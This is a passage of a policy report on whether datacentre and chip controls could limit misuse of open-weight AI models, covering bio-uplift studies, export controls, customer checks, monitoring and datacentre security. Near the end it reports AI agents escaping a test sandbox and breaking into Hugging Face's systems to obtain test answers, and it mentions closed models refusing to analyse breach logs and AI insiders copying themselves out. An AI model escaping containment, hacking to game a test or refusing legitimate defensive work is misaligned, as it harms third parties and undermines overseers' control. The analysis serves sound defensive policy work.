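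Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that model the production of a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. People in the second group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens over the whole trial, less than the 2.5 million that UK AISI sets as its standard limit for a single attempt at a short hacking task. The researchers checked whether people who used the models more were more likely to succeed on one task, cell culture, and found no significant association.

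One reply is that a weapon maker also needs materials, equipment and skill. The trial's main result supports this, since 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real weapon maker would have to find. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that people working alone gain information from AI but still lack expertise and the ability to do the physical work. Organised groups can pool their skills and benefit more from the same advice.

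Better models may be weakening this barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the trial's transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so inexperience was not the only thing that held the participants back. The models of 2026 gave more accurate advice. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that on biology tasks done entirely at a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that the models alone often did better still. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on inexperience as a protection. Their organisation, SecureBio, also took part in the reanalysis of the transcripts, so the two papers are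 not independent.

There is less direct evidence on recent open-weight models. The AI company Reflection tested whether its Beam model gave a novice more help than Kimi K3 did in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as small and its result as not statistically significant.

The other barriers, however strong, are not a reason to control compute. A shortage of materials and skill may stop most would-be weapon makers, but it would do so with or without a limit on datacentres. If better advice overcomes that shortage, the limit will not stop them either.

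Making a weapon is a long project, but it takes far fewer tokens when a person does the work and the model only advises. The trial gave each participant 156 hours in the laboratory. By UK AISI's rule of thumb, an agent doing that much work itself would need billions of tokens, while the heaviest user needed about a thousandth of that. Long projects are more likely to need a lot of compute when an AI system carries them out at a computer over many rounds of design and testing. But even a billion tokens would cost a few hundred dollars at most, at the open-weight prices above.

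The objection therefore holds for advice. A limit on chips could matter there only if it left a weapon maker without any machine able to run a good enough model, which depends on what models ordinary hardware can run. The objection is weak for very large populations of agents and for training new models, because both inherently require a lot of compute.

### The harms in order of compute

The chip figures below assume $2 per chip-hour and, for fraud, the invented rate of 50 agents per server.

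| Harm | Rough compute need | Would a datacentre limit bind? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a would-be weapon maker | Up to 1.4 million tokens over eight weeks; minutes on one server | No, if any available machine can hold a good enough model | Good on compute used; weak on how much current models help |
| Attack on one computer system | From $1 to several hundred dollars; up to several hundred chip-hours | No | Good for test tasks; weak for well-defended networks |
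| Fraud or influence campaign aimed at a million people | One server for two days for short messages; a hundred servers for long conversations | Rarely; other obstacles probably come first | Weak: simulations and arithmetic |
| Attacks on 100,000 systems | About 500,000 chip-hours | It would slow the campaign | Weak: extrapolation from test costs |
| Autonomous agents | 340 to 13,000 chips for ten thousand agents; a thousand times more for ten million | Yes for millions of agents; only a very tight limit for thousands | Moderate on the link with compute; weak on exact numbers |
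| AI research that produces stronger models | Thousands of chips for weeks, plus experiments | Yes for large new models; no for minor fine-tuning | Good on training; weak on how far extra inference can replace it |

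## How can access to large datacentres be controlled?

Controls on datacentres matter most for harms that need thousands of chips, such as those caused by very large populations of agents. A government can apply these controls when someone buys or rents chips, while a customer's programs are running, or inside the chips themselves. Most proposals grew out of worries about training new models, and some would do little to stop a person who has already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro from running a great many copies of it.

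### Tracking chips and restricting their export

Under American export controls, a seller needs a licence from the Commerce Department to ship chips that exceed certain performance limits to China and some other countries. Officials consider the chip, the buyer and the intended use, and can refuse the licence. They can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, after which American firms need a licence to supply it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares twenty hardware-based controls and finds that governments have put export control into practice most fully.

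Rules on chip sales are weakest after the sale. They depend on officials being able to confirm where a chip ends up, notice when a middleman in another country passes it on, and stop a barred customer from renting the same computing power over the internet. Ansari points out that the rules themselves give officials no way to do any of this.

Opinions differ on how many chips smugglers divert. Anthropic called smuggling "rampant" in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models. Belfield, a researcher whom Ansari cites, thinks the controls have been "mostly successful" and that smugglers have diverted few chips. But even 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would be 200,000 H100-equivalents. If each server ran 50 agents, which is an invented figure, those chips could run 1.25 million agents.

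A registry of AI chips would make missing ones easier to notice. Manufacturers would give every chip an identifier, and its owners would report each sale, installation and disposal, much as nuclear facilities account for their uranium. Ansari thinks regulators could build a registry with engineering work but no fundamental research. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made chips this advanced in 2023, so registration could start there. Inspectors could then visit a datacentre and compare the chips in the racks with the registry. Inspections take a lot of labour and show only which chips are present at the time, but they need no new technology.

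Neither export licences nor a registry would catch someone who remotely rents chips that are where they are supposed to be. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that fail in their aims and have serious drawbacks. But the gap for rented chips could also be a reason to extend the controls from the sale of chips to their remote use.

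### What export controls can do once weights are public

In June 2026 the United States tried controlling a model instead of chips. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Lawfare, this was the first American export control on an AI model, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download the next day. The government lifted the restriction after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable models elsewhere.

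Such an order works only on a model that people reach through the developer's servers, so an equivalent order to Moonshot about Kimi K3.1 Pro would achieve nothing. American export law also makes an exception for technology that is already public. A rule of January 2025 covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum essay, quotes the rule's exemption for any model whose weights someone has "published". A few months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

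Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but "only at the right chokepoints". The weights are no longer a chokepoint, but the chips that people need to run them could be, as could the chips that Moonshot needs to train its next model.

Anthropic's argument for chip controls concerns that next model. China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, and more training compute generally produces a stronger model. Anthropic concludes that Chinese developers need American chips to build more powerful models than American developers do. It mainly fears that an authoritarian government will end up with the most powerful AI, whether or not anyone publishes the weights. But it says chip controls also help "indirectly" against cyberattacks and biological attacks,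 because they make it harder to train strong models outside US jurisdiction. People with harmful aims would then have, for example, a weaker Moonshot model to download.

This is plausible, but the effect is probably modest. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but points out that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models. Developers can make up for some of the missing chips with more efficient algorithms or with distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, and wants governments to crack down on it.

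As a rough estimate from Raschka's figures, if chip controls had prevented every Chinese release, the best open-weight model on 3 December would have been at most 84 days further behind the closed frontier, the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. This assumes that Amazon would have built Ergo anyway. The delay could help people repairing vulnerable software, but it would not keep dangerous abilities out of circulation. Chip controls also do not apply to American companies that publish weights. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, similarly thinks that export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads.

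Anthropic sells closed models that compete with the Chinese ones, so it has a commercial interest in the policy. However, in its statement Anthropic proposes mandatory safety tests, rather than chip controls, as the main answer to misuse. The tests would apply to all sufficiently capable models before release, open or closed, and Anthropic acknowledges that China would have to take part.

### Checking who rents the chips

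Know-your-customer rules would require compute providers to establish who their customers are before supplying large amounts of compute, as banks must before moving large sums. Customers would have to disclose their identity, real owners, key staff and the purpose of the work. The provider would check the answers, keep records and report to the government where the law required it. If the answers were false or alarming, the provider could refuse the customer or close the account.

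Egan and Heim proposed such a scheme for advanced AI in 2023. As Ansari describes it, the provider would count the chip-hours each customer used and raise a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a legal threshold. It would not have to look at the customer's data or code. In 2024 Heim and other co-authors argued that compute providers could support regulation by securing hardware, keeping records, verifying what customers told them and enforcing the rules. Providers already record chip-hours, types of chip and network use to bill customers and detect fraud. Heim and his co-authors therefore rated collecting this information "highly feasible", and noted that providers often suspend accounts already.

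A cloud provider can close a customer's account, which stops whatever the customer is running on its servers. Unlike an export licence, this control can reach someone running a released model, and the provider needs no influence over the model or its developer. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, but it doesn't affect the provider's ability to cut off the server.

The thresholds that governments have used for training are too high to limit the running of agents. The American executive order of 2023 included reporting on computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster would need 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second to reach that threshold, which is enough to run 625,000 agents at the invented rate. A limit based on total computation used would also miss a lot. At full efficiency, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million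 chip-hours on such chips. Ten thousand agents on 1,600 chips would use half of that in a year, and the campaign of attacks on 100,000 systems would use less than 2%.

A lower threshold looks practical for large customers. At $2 per chip-hour, 1,600 chips cost $28 million a year, and few customers can spend that much without the provider knowing something about them. Even 340 chips, the low estimate for ten thousand agents, would cost $6 million a year. Checking everyone who spends more than $1 million would cover both cases if the group rented from a single provider under one name.

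Rogue users could, however, divide their work among several providers so that no provider sees the total. Researchers have discussed this mostly as a problem for training, where chips have to exchange data and dividing the work makes it less efficient. Inference is easier to divide because separate agents need to communicate far less. Providers could detect some of this divided work by sharing information about their customers, but nobody has set up a system for doing so, and it would reduce privacy and possibly competition.

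Customer checks are harder to enforce across borders, because a customer rejected by one country's providers can try another's. Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* that a request to a model may come from one country and go to a company in a second, which serves it from a datacentre in a third on chips designed in a fourth. Each of those governments has some power over the transaction, but none controls all of it. The chip designer's government could extend customer checks to other countries by making them a condition of selling chips to foreign providers, as long as the condition still applied after the sale. Compute providers would still be unable to check anyone who owns their own chips.

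The executive order of 2023 is weaker evidence that such checks are workable than Ansari's earlier paper suggests. The order required providers to verify foreign customers and report large training runs, but the Commerce Department never put its proposed detailed rules for providers into effect, and the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Banks have long had similar duties, but little is known about how well compute providers would catch customers who lie.

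### Watching what customers run

A provider could also observe the work itself. The least intrusive way is to measure things such as electricity use, network traffic, and chip and memory use. Software then compares these measurements with known patterns. Depending on the result, the provider might ask the customer for an explanation, report the case or stop the work. In one set of tests that Ansari describes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, such software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

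Those tests used ordinary workloads from users who had no reason to hide anything. Researchers have not systematically measured how well the software works when users try to disguise what they are running, and its accuracy falls when a customer spreads the work over several providers. Electricity use is an even cruder sign. Based on figures for a typical new datacentre, one H100 needs about 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. The 1,600 chips in the example above would draw 2 megawatts, a tenth of that datacentre's capacity. A meter would register this power use but could not distinguish the chips' work from a climate simulation or a bank's financial models.

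Recognising AI work is much easier than recognising harmful AI work. A criminal searching for flaws in a company's network may run the same model with the same tools as a security firm the company has hired to find them, and their chips will show nearly the same pattern. Only the security firm has the company's permission, and measuring the chips cannot reveal that.

Even a very good detector would flag mostly innocent customers, because rogue ones are rare. Suppose, generously, that software could spot 95% of rogue customers and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others. If 100 of 100,000 customers were rogue, the software would flag 95 of them and 4,995 innocent ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged customers would be rogue. A provider could not close all those accounts, but it could use the flags to decide whose identity and business to examine more closely. Monitoring is therefore more useful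 as an addition to customer checks than as a replacement.

A provider would learn more by reading the requests sent to a model and its answers. A company that serves a model to the public can inspect both, limit the number of requests from each user and block dangerous outputs. A person who rents bare servers and installs a downloaded model controls the software and can leave out the filters. To read the content, the provider would have to inspect the customer's machine, which may hold medical records or trade secrets. Ansari compares the legal problem of monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications rather than to financial reporting. He finds it unsettled whether European and American privacy law would allow monitoring detailed enough for enforcement.

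Engineers hope to avoid this choice with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that hide code and data even from the machine's owner. They can also issue a signed statement identifying the running program, so a customer could prove to a regulator that a server was running a particular model without revealing what the model was working on. Nvidia's H100 has such an area, but as of Ansari's April paper the technology did not support work spread over many chips. Heim and his co-authors judged in 2024 that providers could not yet verify a workload in detail without seeing the customer's code or data.

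The proof would be of limited use for a released model. It could show that a server is running an unmodified copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that is legal, and thousands of respectable businesses may be doing it. The proof would be more useful if the law allowed only approved versions on rented servers, since a copy without safeguards would then fail the check. Such a law would restrict open-weight models much more broadly than anything in force, and it would block many harmless modifications. The same protected areas also make it harder for a provider to see what a customer is doing when nobody requires a proof.

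### Restrictions built into the chips

Location checks are the most developed of the proposals for changing the chips themselves. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance *d* from the server is at most

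*d* ≤ 300*t* / 2 kilometres

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Real networks are slower than light, so the true distance is usually much shorter. Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but it can seem closer only if another device answers in its place. Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari summarises, think that several dozen such servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

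Nvidia seems to agree that tracking is possible. Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring a bill that would require it, told a reporter that Nvidia's representatives had said in private that the company could meet the bill's tracking requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

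A location check can reveal a smuggled chip, which would reduce the supply of chips beyond the reach of any rule. It doesn't show what the chip is running, so a rogue group that rented servers in Virginia would pass every check.

Remote shut-off could give more control. In the most detailed design Ansari reviews, a chip contains thousands of small security circuits, each controlling a part the chip needs. A signed licence allows the chip a certain amount of use, and the chip stops working when that allowance runs out unless someone renews it. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of an H100's transistors. In another design, the chip would slow to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired.

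Such a switch would stop any program, including a released model without safeguards. But the authorities would first have to learn which chips to turn off, through customer checks or monitoring. A cooperative provider that already knew could close the account instead. The switch is therefore most useful when the owner refuses to act, or when nobody knows who has the chip and the licence lapses by default. Customers and governments would also have to trust whoever issued the licences. Most of that power would fall to the United States, where the leading chip designers are, and Ansari expects many importing countries to find this unacceptable. Designers have suggested that several governments could share the decision, but nobody has worked out the details. The switch would also be an attractive target for attackers.

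The larger problem is how long the controls would take to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop strong controls inside chips, and that four more years would pass before enough chips had them. If the firms started now, enough chips would have the controls some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The plan also depends on a few companies continuing to make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari warns that this may not last, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry.

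Some proposals would restrict the connections between chips so that nobody could link enough of them for a prohibited training run. These restrictions would have little effect on a rogue population of agents, because each copy of a model needs fast connections only among the chips that hold it. A group with a thousand small clusters could run a thousand or more copies.

### How ready the controls are, and against whom

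Ansari has written the most systematic assessment of these measures, in two papers that each rate twenty mechanisms. The April paper covers hardware. *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, covers inference. It sorts the mechanisms into six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement, and rates each on a four-point scale:

1. Currently deployable: a major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology.
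2. Near-term: the technology exists, but providers would need two to three years to integrate it or make it work at scale.
3. Requires research and development: key components are missing and may take five to ten years.
4. Speculative: the mechanism exists only as an idea.

Ansari classes fifteen of the twenty mechanisms as "deployable", the top category, after examining the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. These include counting the tokens each customer uses, identifying account holders, limiting the rate of requests, confining agents to isolated environments and suspending a customer. Of the other five, two are near-term, two require research and one is speculative, so regulators would seldom have to wait for an invention. But "deployable" means only that a commercial basis exists, not that a regulator could rely on the mechanism against someone determined to get around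 it.

To test that, Ansari rates every mechanism against people in four roles: the model's developer, the operator who runs it, the user who sends requests, and the person who fine-tunes it. He considers three levels of capability for each role, the highest being a state's. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms he considers adequate against hostile users and operators. The operator figures are totals of the ratings he describes.

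| Hostile party | Low capability | Medium capability | State-level capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a model that someone else runs | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Operator who runs the model | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and installs it on rented servers is an operator, so the lower row applies. Against a capable state that runs a model itself, seventeen mechanisms are inadequate and three give partial protection, because most of the twenty work through a provider's platform and a state can run the model on its own machines. Even the count of nine that work against weak operators may be too high for released models, because Ansari rated services that large commercial providers run and treats self-hosted models as a limit on how far the ratings apply.

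Fine-tuning weakens the controls further because it can defeat safeguards that depend on the model's own behaviour. But account limits, external filters and suspensions can still work, because the provider applies them from outside the model. Ansari's ratings give little weight to these outside controls, so they may understate what a compute provider could do about a modified model.

A second person independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two raters agreed exactly on five, and the second was one point more cautious on the other two. Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. The unweighted kappa is 0.53, which is only moderate. Seven mechanisms are too few to put much trust in either number, and the check did not cover the 240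 ratings of how each mechanism would stand up to an adversary.

The hardware ratings look less encouraging. The most mature entries in Ansari's April paper are mainly administrative: providers' billing records, power meters, inspections, account suspension, export controls and the reporting of large training runs. Counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained and remote shut-off all need research. The paper's main conclusion is that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature. In Ansari's view, the hardware would not have to resist tampering perfectly. It would only have to make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and show traces of any interference by a state.

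The totals of the two papers are not directly comparable. *Beyond Training* describes its scale as identical to the earlier one, but the April paper also counts working prototypes as deployable. Several hardware controls also appear in more than one category, depending on the version. More importantly, *Beyond Training* relies on hardware controls wherever someone runs an open-weight model on a machine that no provider supervises, and the April paper rates most of the controls that could act on such a machine remotely as unready. Neither paper therefore offers much that would work today against someone who owns the chips. The prospects are better for rented chips, since both papers find that providers can already identify customers and cut them off.

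### The law in December 2026

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds the training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The rule has no threshold for inference, so it creates no duty for someone who runs a released model on ten thousand chips, or for the company that rents out the chips. Ansari found that the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice also lack a threshold for inference.

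The threshold also misses some strong models, including Kimi K2.5 if Epoch AI's estimate is right. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 10²⁴ in two years. The Act allows the European Commission to change the threshold but has no formula for adjusting it automatically. Regulators rely on the figures developers report, and no independent technical system exists for checking them.

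In the United States, the main controls are still on chip exports. The government decides case by case whether Nvidia may sell its H200 chips to China. Congress is close to setting stricter rules for the next generation, Blackwell. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips of that class to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that the bill had become part of the Senate's version of the annual defence act.

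On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures to the final package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes this as the last approval three export-control bills needed, and expected the text within days. None of the three bills is law yet.

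Negotiators have also been considering the Chip Security Act for the defence package. The version a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips, so that officials could detect illegal diversion. The department could choose among several methods, including location signals and inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of surprise ones, which would give a dishonest owner time to move chips beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and the department could address it by choosing a stricter method.

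The bill's larger limitation for released models is that it covers only chips that go to foreign countries or change hands there, so it would leave out the many AI clusters in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which is not law either, would allow the government to apply export controls when foreign customers use American chips over the internet. It would still not cover an American customer running a harmful model in an American datacentre.

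Several bills to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, are before Congress, but none has become law. The Trump administration has its own framework for reviewing models but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that this left it unclear which models the framework covers. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the government's risk review leaves out open-weight models, after an industry campaign against restrictions on them.

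China could do more than the United States to stop future Chinese releases. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. If Beijing adopts them, the successors of Kimi K3.1 Pro might never be released abroad, but people elsewhere could keep running the models they already have.

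## How well could datacentres withstand a cyber takeover?

A provider that checks its customers and closes suspicious accounts can limit rogue use only while it controls its own machines. If intruders take over a datacentre, its chips become unsecured compute. In the invented example of 10 million chips with 0.1% unsecured, rogue users have 10,000 chips and can run 62,500 agents. A typical new datacentre holds about 16,000 H100s, so taking one over would bring them to 26,000 chips and 162,500 agents. Taking over a datacentre with 100,000 chips would let them run eleven times as many agents as before. A single takeover makes a bigger difference proportionally when the other controls work well, because rogue users start with fewer chips.

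### Stolen weights, sabotage and stolen chips

Most work on datacentre security tries to prevent the theft of model weights. Preventing theft matters only for closed models, since anyone can already download open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) excludes public models because securing particular copies of them has no value.

Intruders could also sabotage a datacentre by damaging its equipment, corrupting its models or shutting it down. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security, argued in a 2025 talk that sabotage would remain a danger even if Chinese open-weight models caught up with American ones, because rivals would have more reason to set each other back (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). Her talk otherwise dealt with closed models. Sabotage gives rogue users no extra agents, but it could deprive defenders of compute they rely on.

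The limit fails directly only when intruders run their own work on the chips. To do this they have to keep their access to the datacentre, whereas a thief stealing weights needs access only long enough to copy them. The computing intruders gain is the number of chips they control multiplied by the hours they control them. The campaign against 100,000 systems described earlier would need about 500,000 chip-hours. Intruders with all 16,000 chips of a typical new datacentre would have that much after 31 hours, while those with 1% of the chips would need about four months. So a datacentre can still help limit rogue use after a break-in, provided its operator finds the intruders quickly.

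### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities. It then defined a security level (SL) for each class, meaning the protection a system needs to stop attackers of that class most of the time.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
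| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attempts |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual hackers, or capable groups pursuing a low-priority target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | Intelligence agencies that can run more than a hundred such operations a year |
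| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of targets such a state cares about most |

The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

SL3 is the most relevant level for the rogue users in this debate, since it covers criminals, terrorists and insiders. But RAND designed the scale around the theft of weights, so a datacentre's level is only a rough guide to how well it would resist a takeover. For example, strict control over who can reach the machines protects both the weights and the chips, but a limit on how much data can leave the building protects the weights without stopping an intruder from using the chips.

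The levels also depend on what attackers can do. If criminals get AI agents as capable as a state's hackers were a few years ago, a datacentre built to SL3 no longer provides SL3 protection.

### Where today's datacentres stand

The public assessments are informal. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some far behind. She stressed that this was her own impression. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 and describes some of Anthropic's measures as close to SL4. A July 2026 RAND report on protecting algorithmic know-how was more guarded, finding only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures for its lower levels.

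If these estimates are right, the leading companies can keep out most criminals but not a determined state. The think tank IAPS reached a similar conclusion after consulting 21 security experts. Its *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reports that new AI datacentres are not on track to resist the most capable states, and that Chinese state hackers have stayed in critical American networks for months or even years before anyone noticed. IAPS expects companies to spend too little on security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach. Companies probably have even less incentive to prevent their chips from being hijacked, since most of the harm would fall on whoever the rogue agents attacked.

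The two security-level estimates cover the companies that develop the leading models. The smaller cloud companies and other chip owners seem to have no public rating. Their security matters too, because intruders can choose the weakest datacentre. Suppose 500 large datacentres each had an independent 0.1% chance of a takeover in a given year. The chance of at least one takeover would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. At 1% each, it would be over 99%. These probabilities are invented. Datacentres that share software or an owner are also not independent, so takeovers may be fewer but affect more datacentres at once.

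Common standards would help smaller owners, but they are at an early stage. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which is groundwork for security guidelines. It covers only the computing systems, leaving buildings, power and staff to separate work. In the same month, NIST held a workshop whose programme included proposed standards for SL3 and SL5 (NIST, 2026). No US federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a datacentre, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

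### What the highest level would cost

Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, brings together engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and datacentre operators. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The group wants AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Companies would have to start now, because secure buildings and suitable chips take years to plan and make.

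There seems to be no reliable public estimate of what SL5 would cost, but the inconvenience it would cause is clearer. Under the draft, the network has no connection to the outside world, and the machines that handle protected models run only software that the company has tested and signed. Large data transfers between the most protected areas must travel on encrypted physical media, which may rule out training a model across several sites.

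In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that companies could use existing technology to build SL5 datacentres for running finished models. The design has limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these constraints make it unsuitable for general use.

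Fixed software would be an excellent defence against a takeover, since an intruder could not simply install another model. But compute providers make their money by running whatever software their customers send over the internet. They could protect the systems that manage the datacentre much more strictly than the rented machines, but could not fix the software across the whole datacentre and stay in business. SL5 might therefore protect the most valuable closed models, while most of the world's AI chips stayed at a lower security level.

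Even SL5 may not be enough against a company's own AI systems. Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers as a new kind of insider. They expect defences against states to help, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for this threat.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a model repository, without a person directing them. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could hack. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and left off the safeguards it applies to its products. The agents had no direct internet access, but they escaped the test environment and obtained answers to the test from Hugging Face's systems.

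*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the campaign lasted about four and a half days and counts some 17,600 recovered actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached several internal groups of servers, a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or the software it distributes. OpenAI (2026) later reported that they also got into four accounts on other companies' services.

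Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when its monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise, connected several signals. Its staff had already stopped the agents and begun to reconstruct events when OpenAI, whose security team had also seen unusual activity, got in touch. Closed commercial models refused to analyse the records because the material looked like an attack. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which helped it contain the breach and finish in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days.

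Afterwards Hugging Face repaired the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened its controls. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and slow alerts may have delayed the company's response, so it also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. OpenAI shut down the prototype and tightened the controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow its research. It later concluded in a technical report that the safeguards it uses for its products would have detected the incident.

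Two outside experts interviewed for *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) faulted the isolation of the test environment, and one also criticised the monitoring. A third, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey, said the agents stood out for their persistence and their ability to combine several security flaws, though they had not invented a new way of hacking.

The breach is strong evidence that AI agents can get into the live systems of a technically skilled company, but weaker evidence that they could seize a datacentre. The agents were looking for test answers, and neither company has reported that the agents used Hugging Face's chips to run models of their own. Hugging Face also noticed them within days, despite having far fewer resources than Google or Microsoft. But four and a half days would be a long time to lose control of a large datacentre. Intruders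 who held 16,000 chips for that long would have 1.7 million chip-hours, slightly more than training Kimi K2.5 would take at full efficiency, based on Epoch AI's estimate.

The agents also already had compute, because they were running on chips under OpenAI's control. For several days they made rogue use of part of one of the world's best-funded AI operations without anyone having broken into it. METR had warned of this risk a few months before.

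The models involved were closed, and one of them, a prototype, was never meant for release. UK AISI has estimated that downloadable models lag four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If that still holds, people will be able to download a model about as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol by early 2027. However, it is unclear how much the prototype contributed to the breach, and some developers now remove hacking skills from their models before release.

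### Criminals on other people's servers

Criminals have used other people's computing power for years, mostly to mine cryptocurrency, which turns computation directly into money. In 2018 the security company RedLock found intruders doing this in Tesla's cloud account. In May 2020 operators in Britain, Germany and Switzerland took supercomputers offline after a series of break-ins, and a European security team reported that one group was using academic datacentres for mining.

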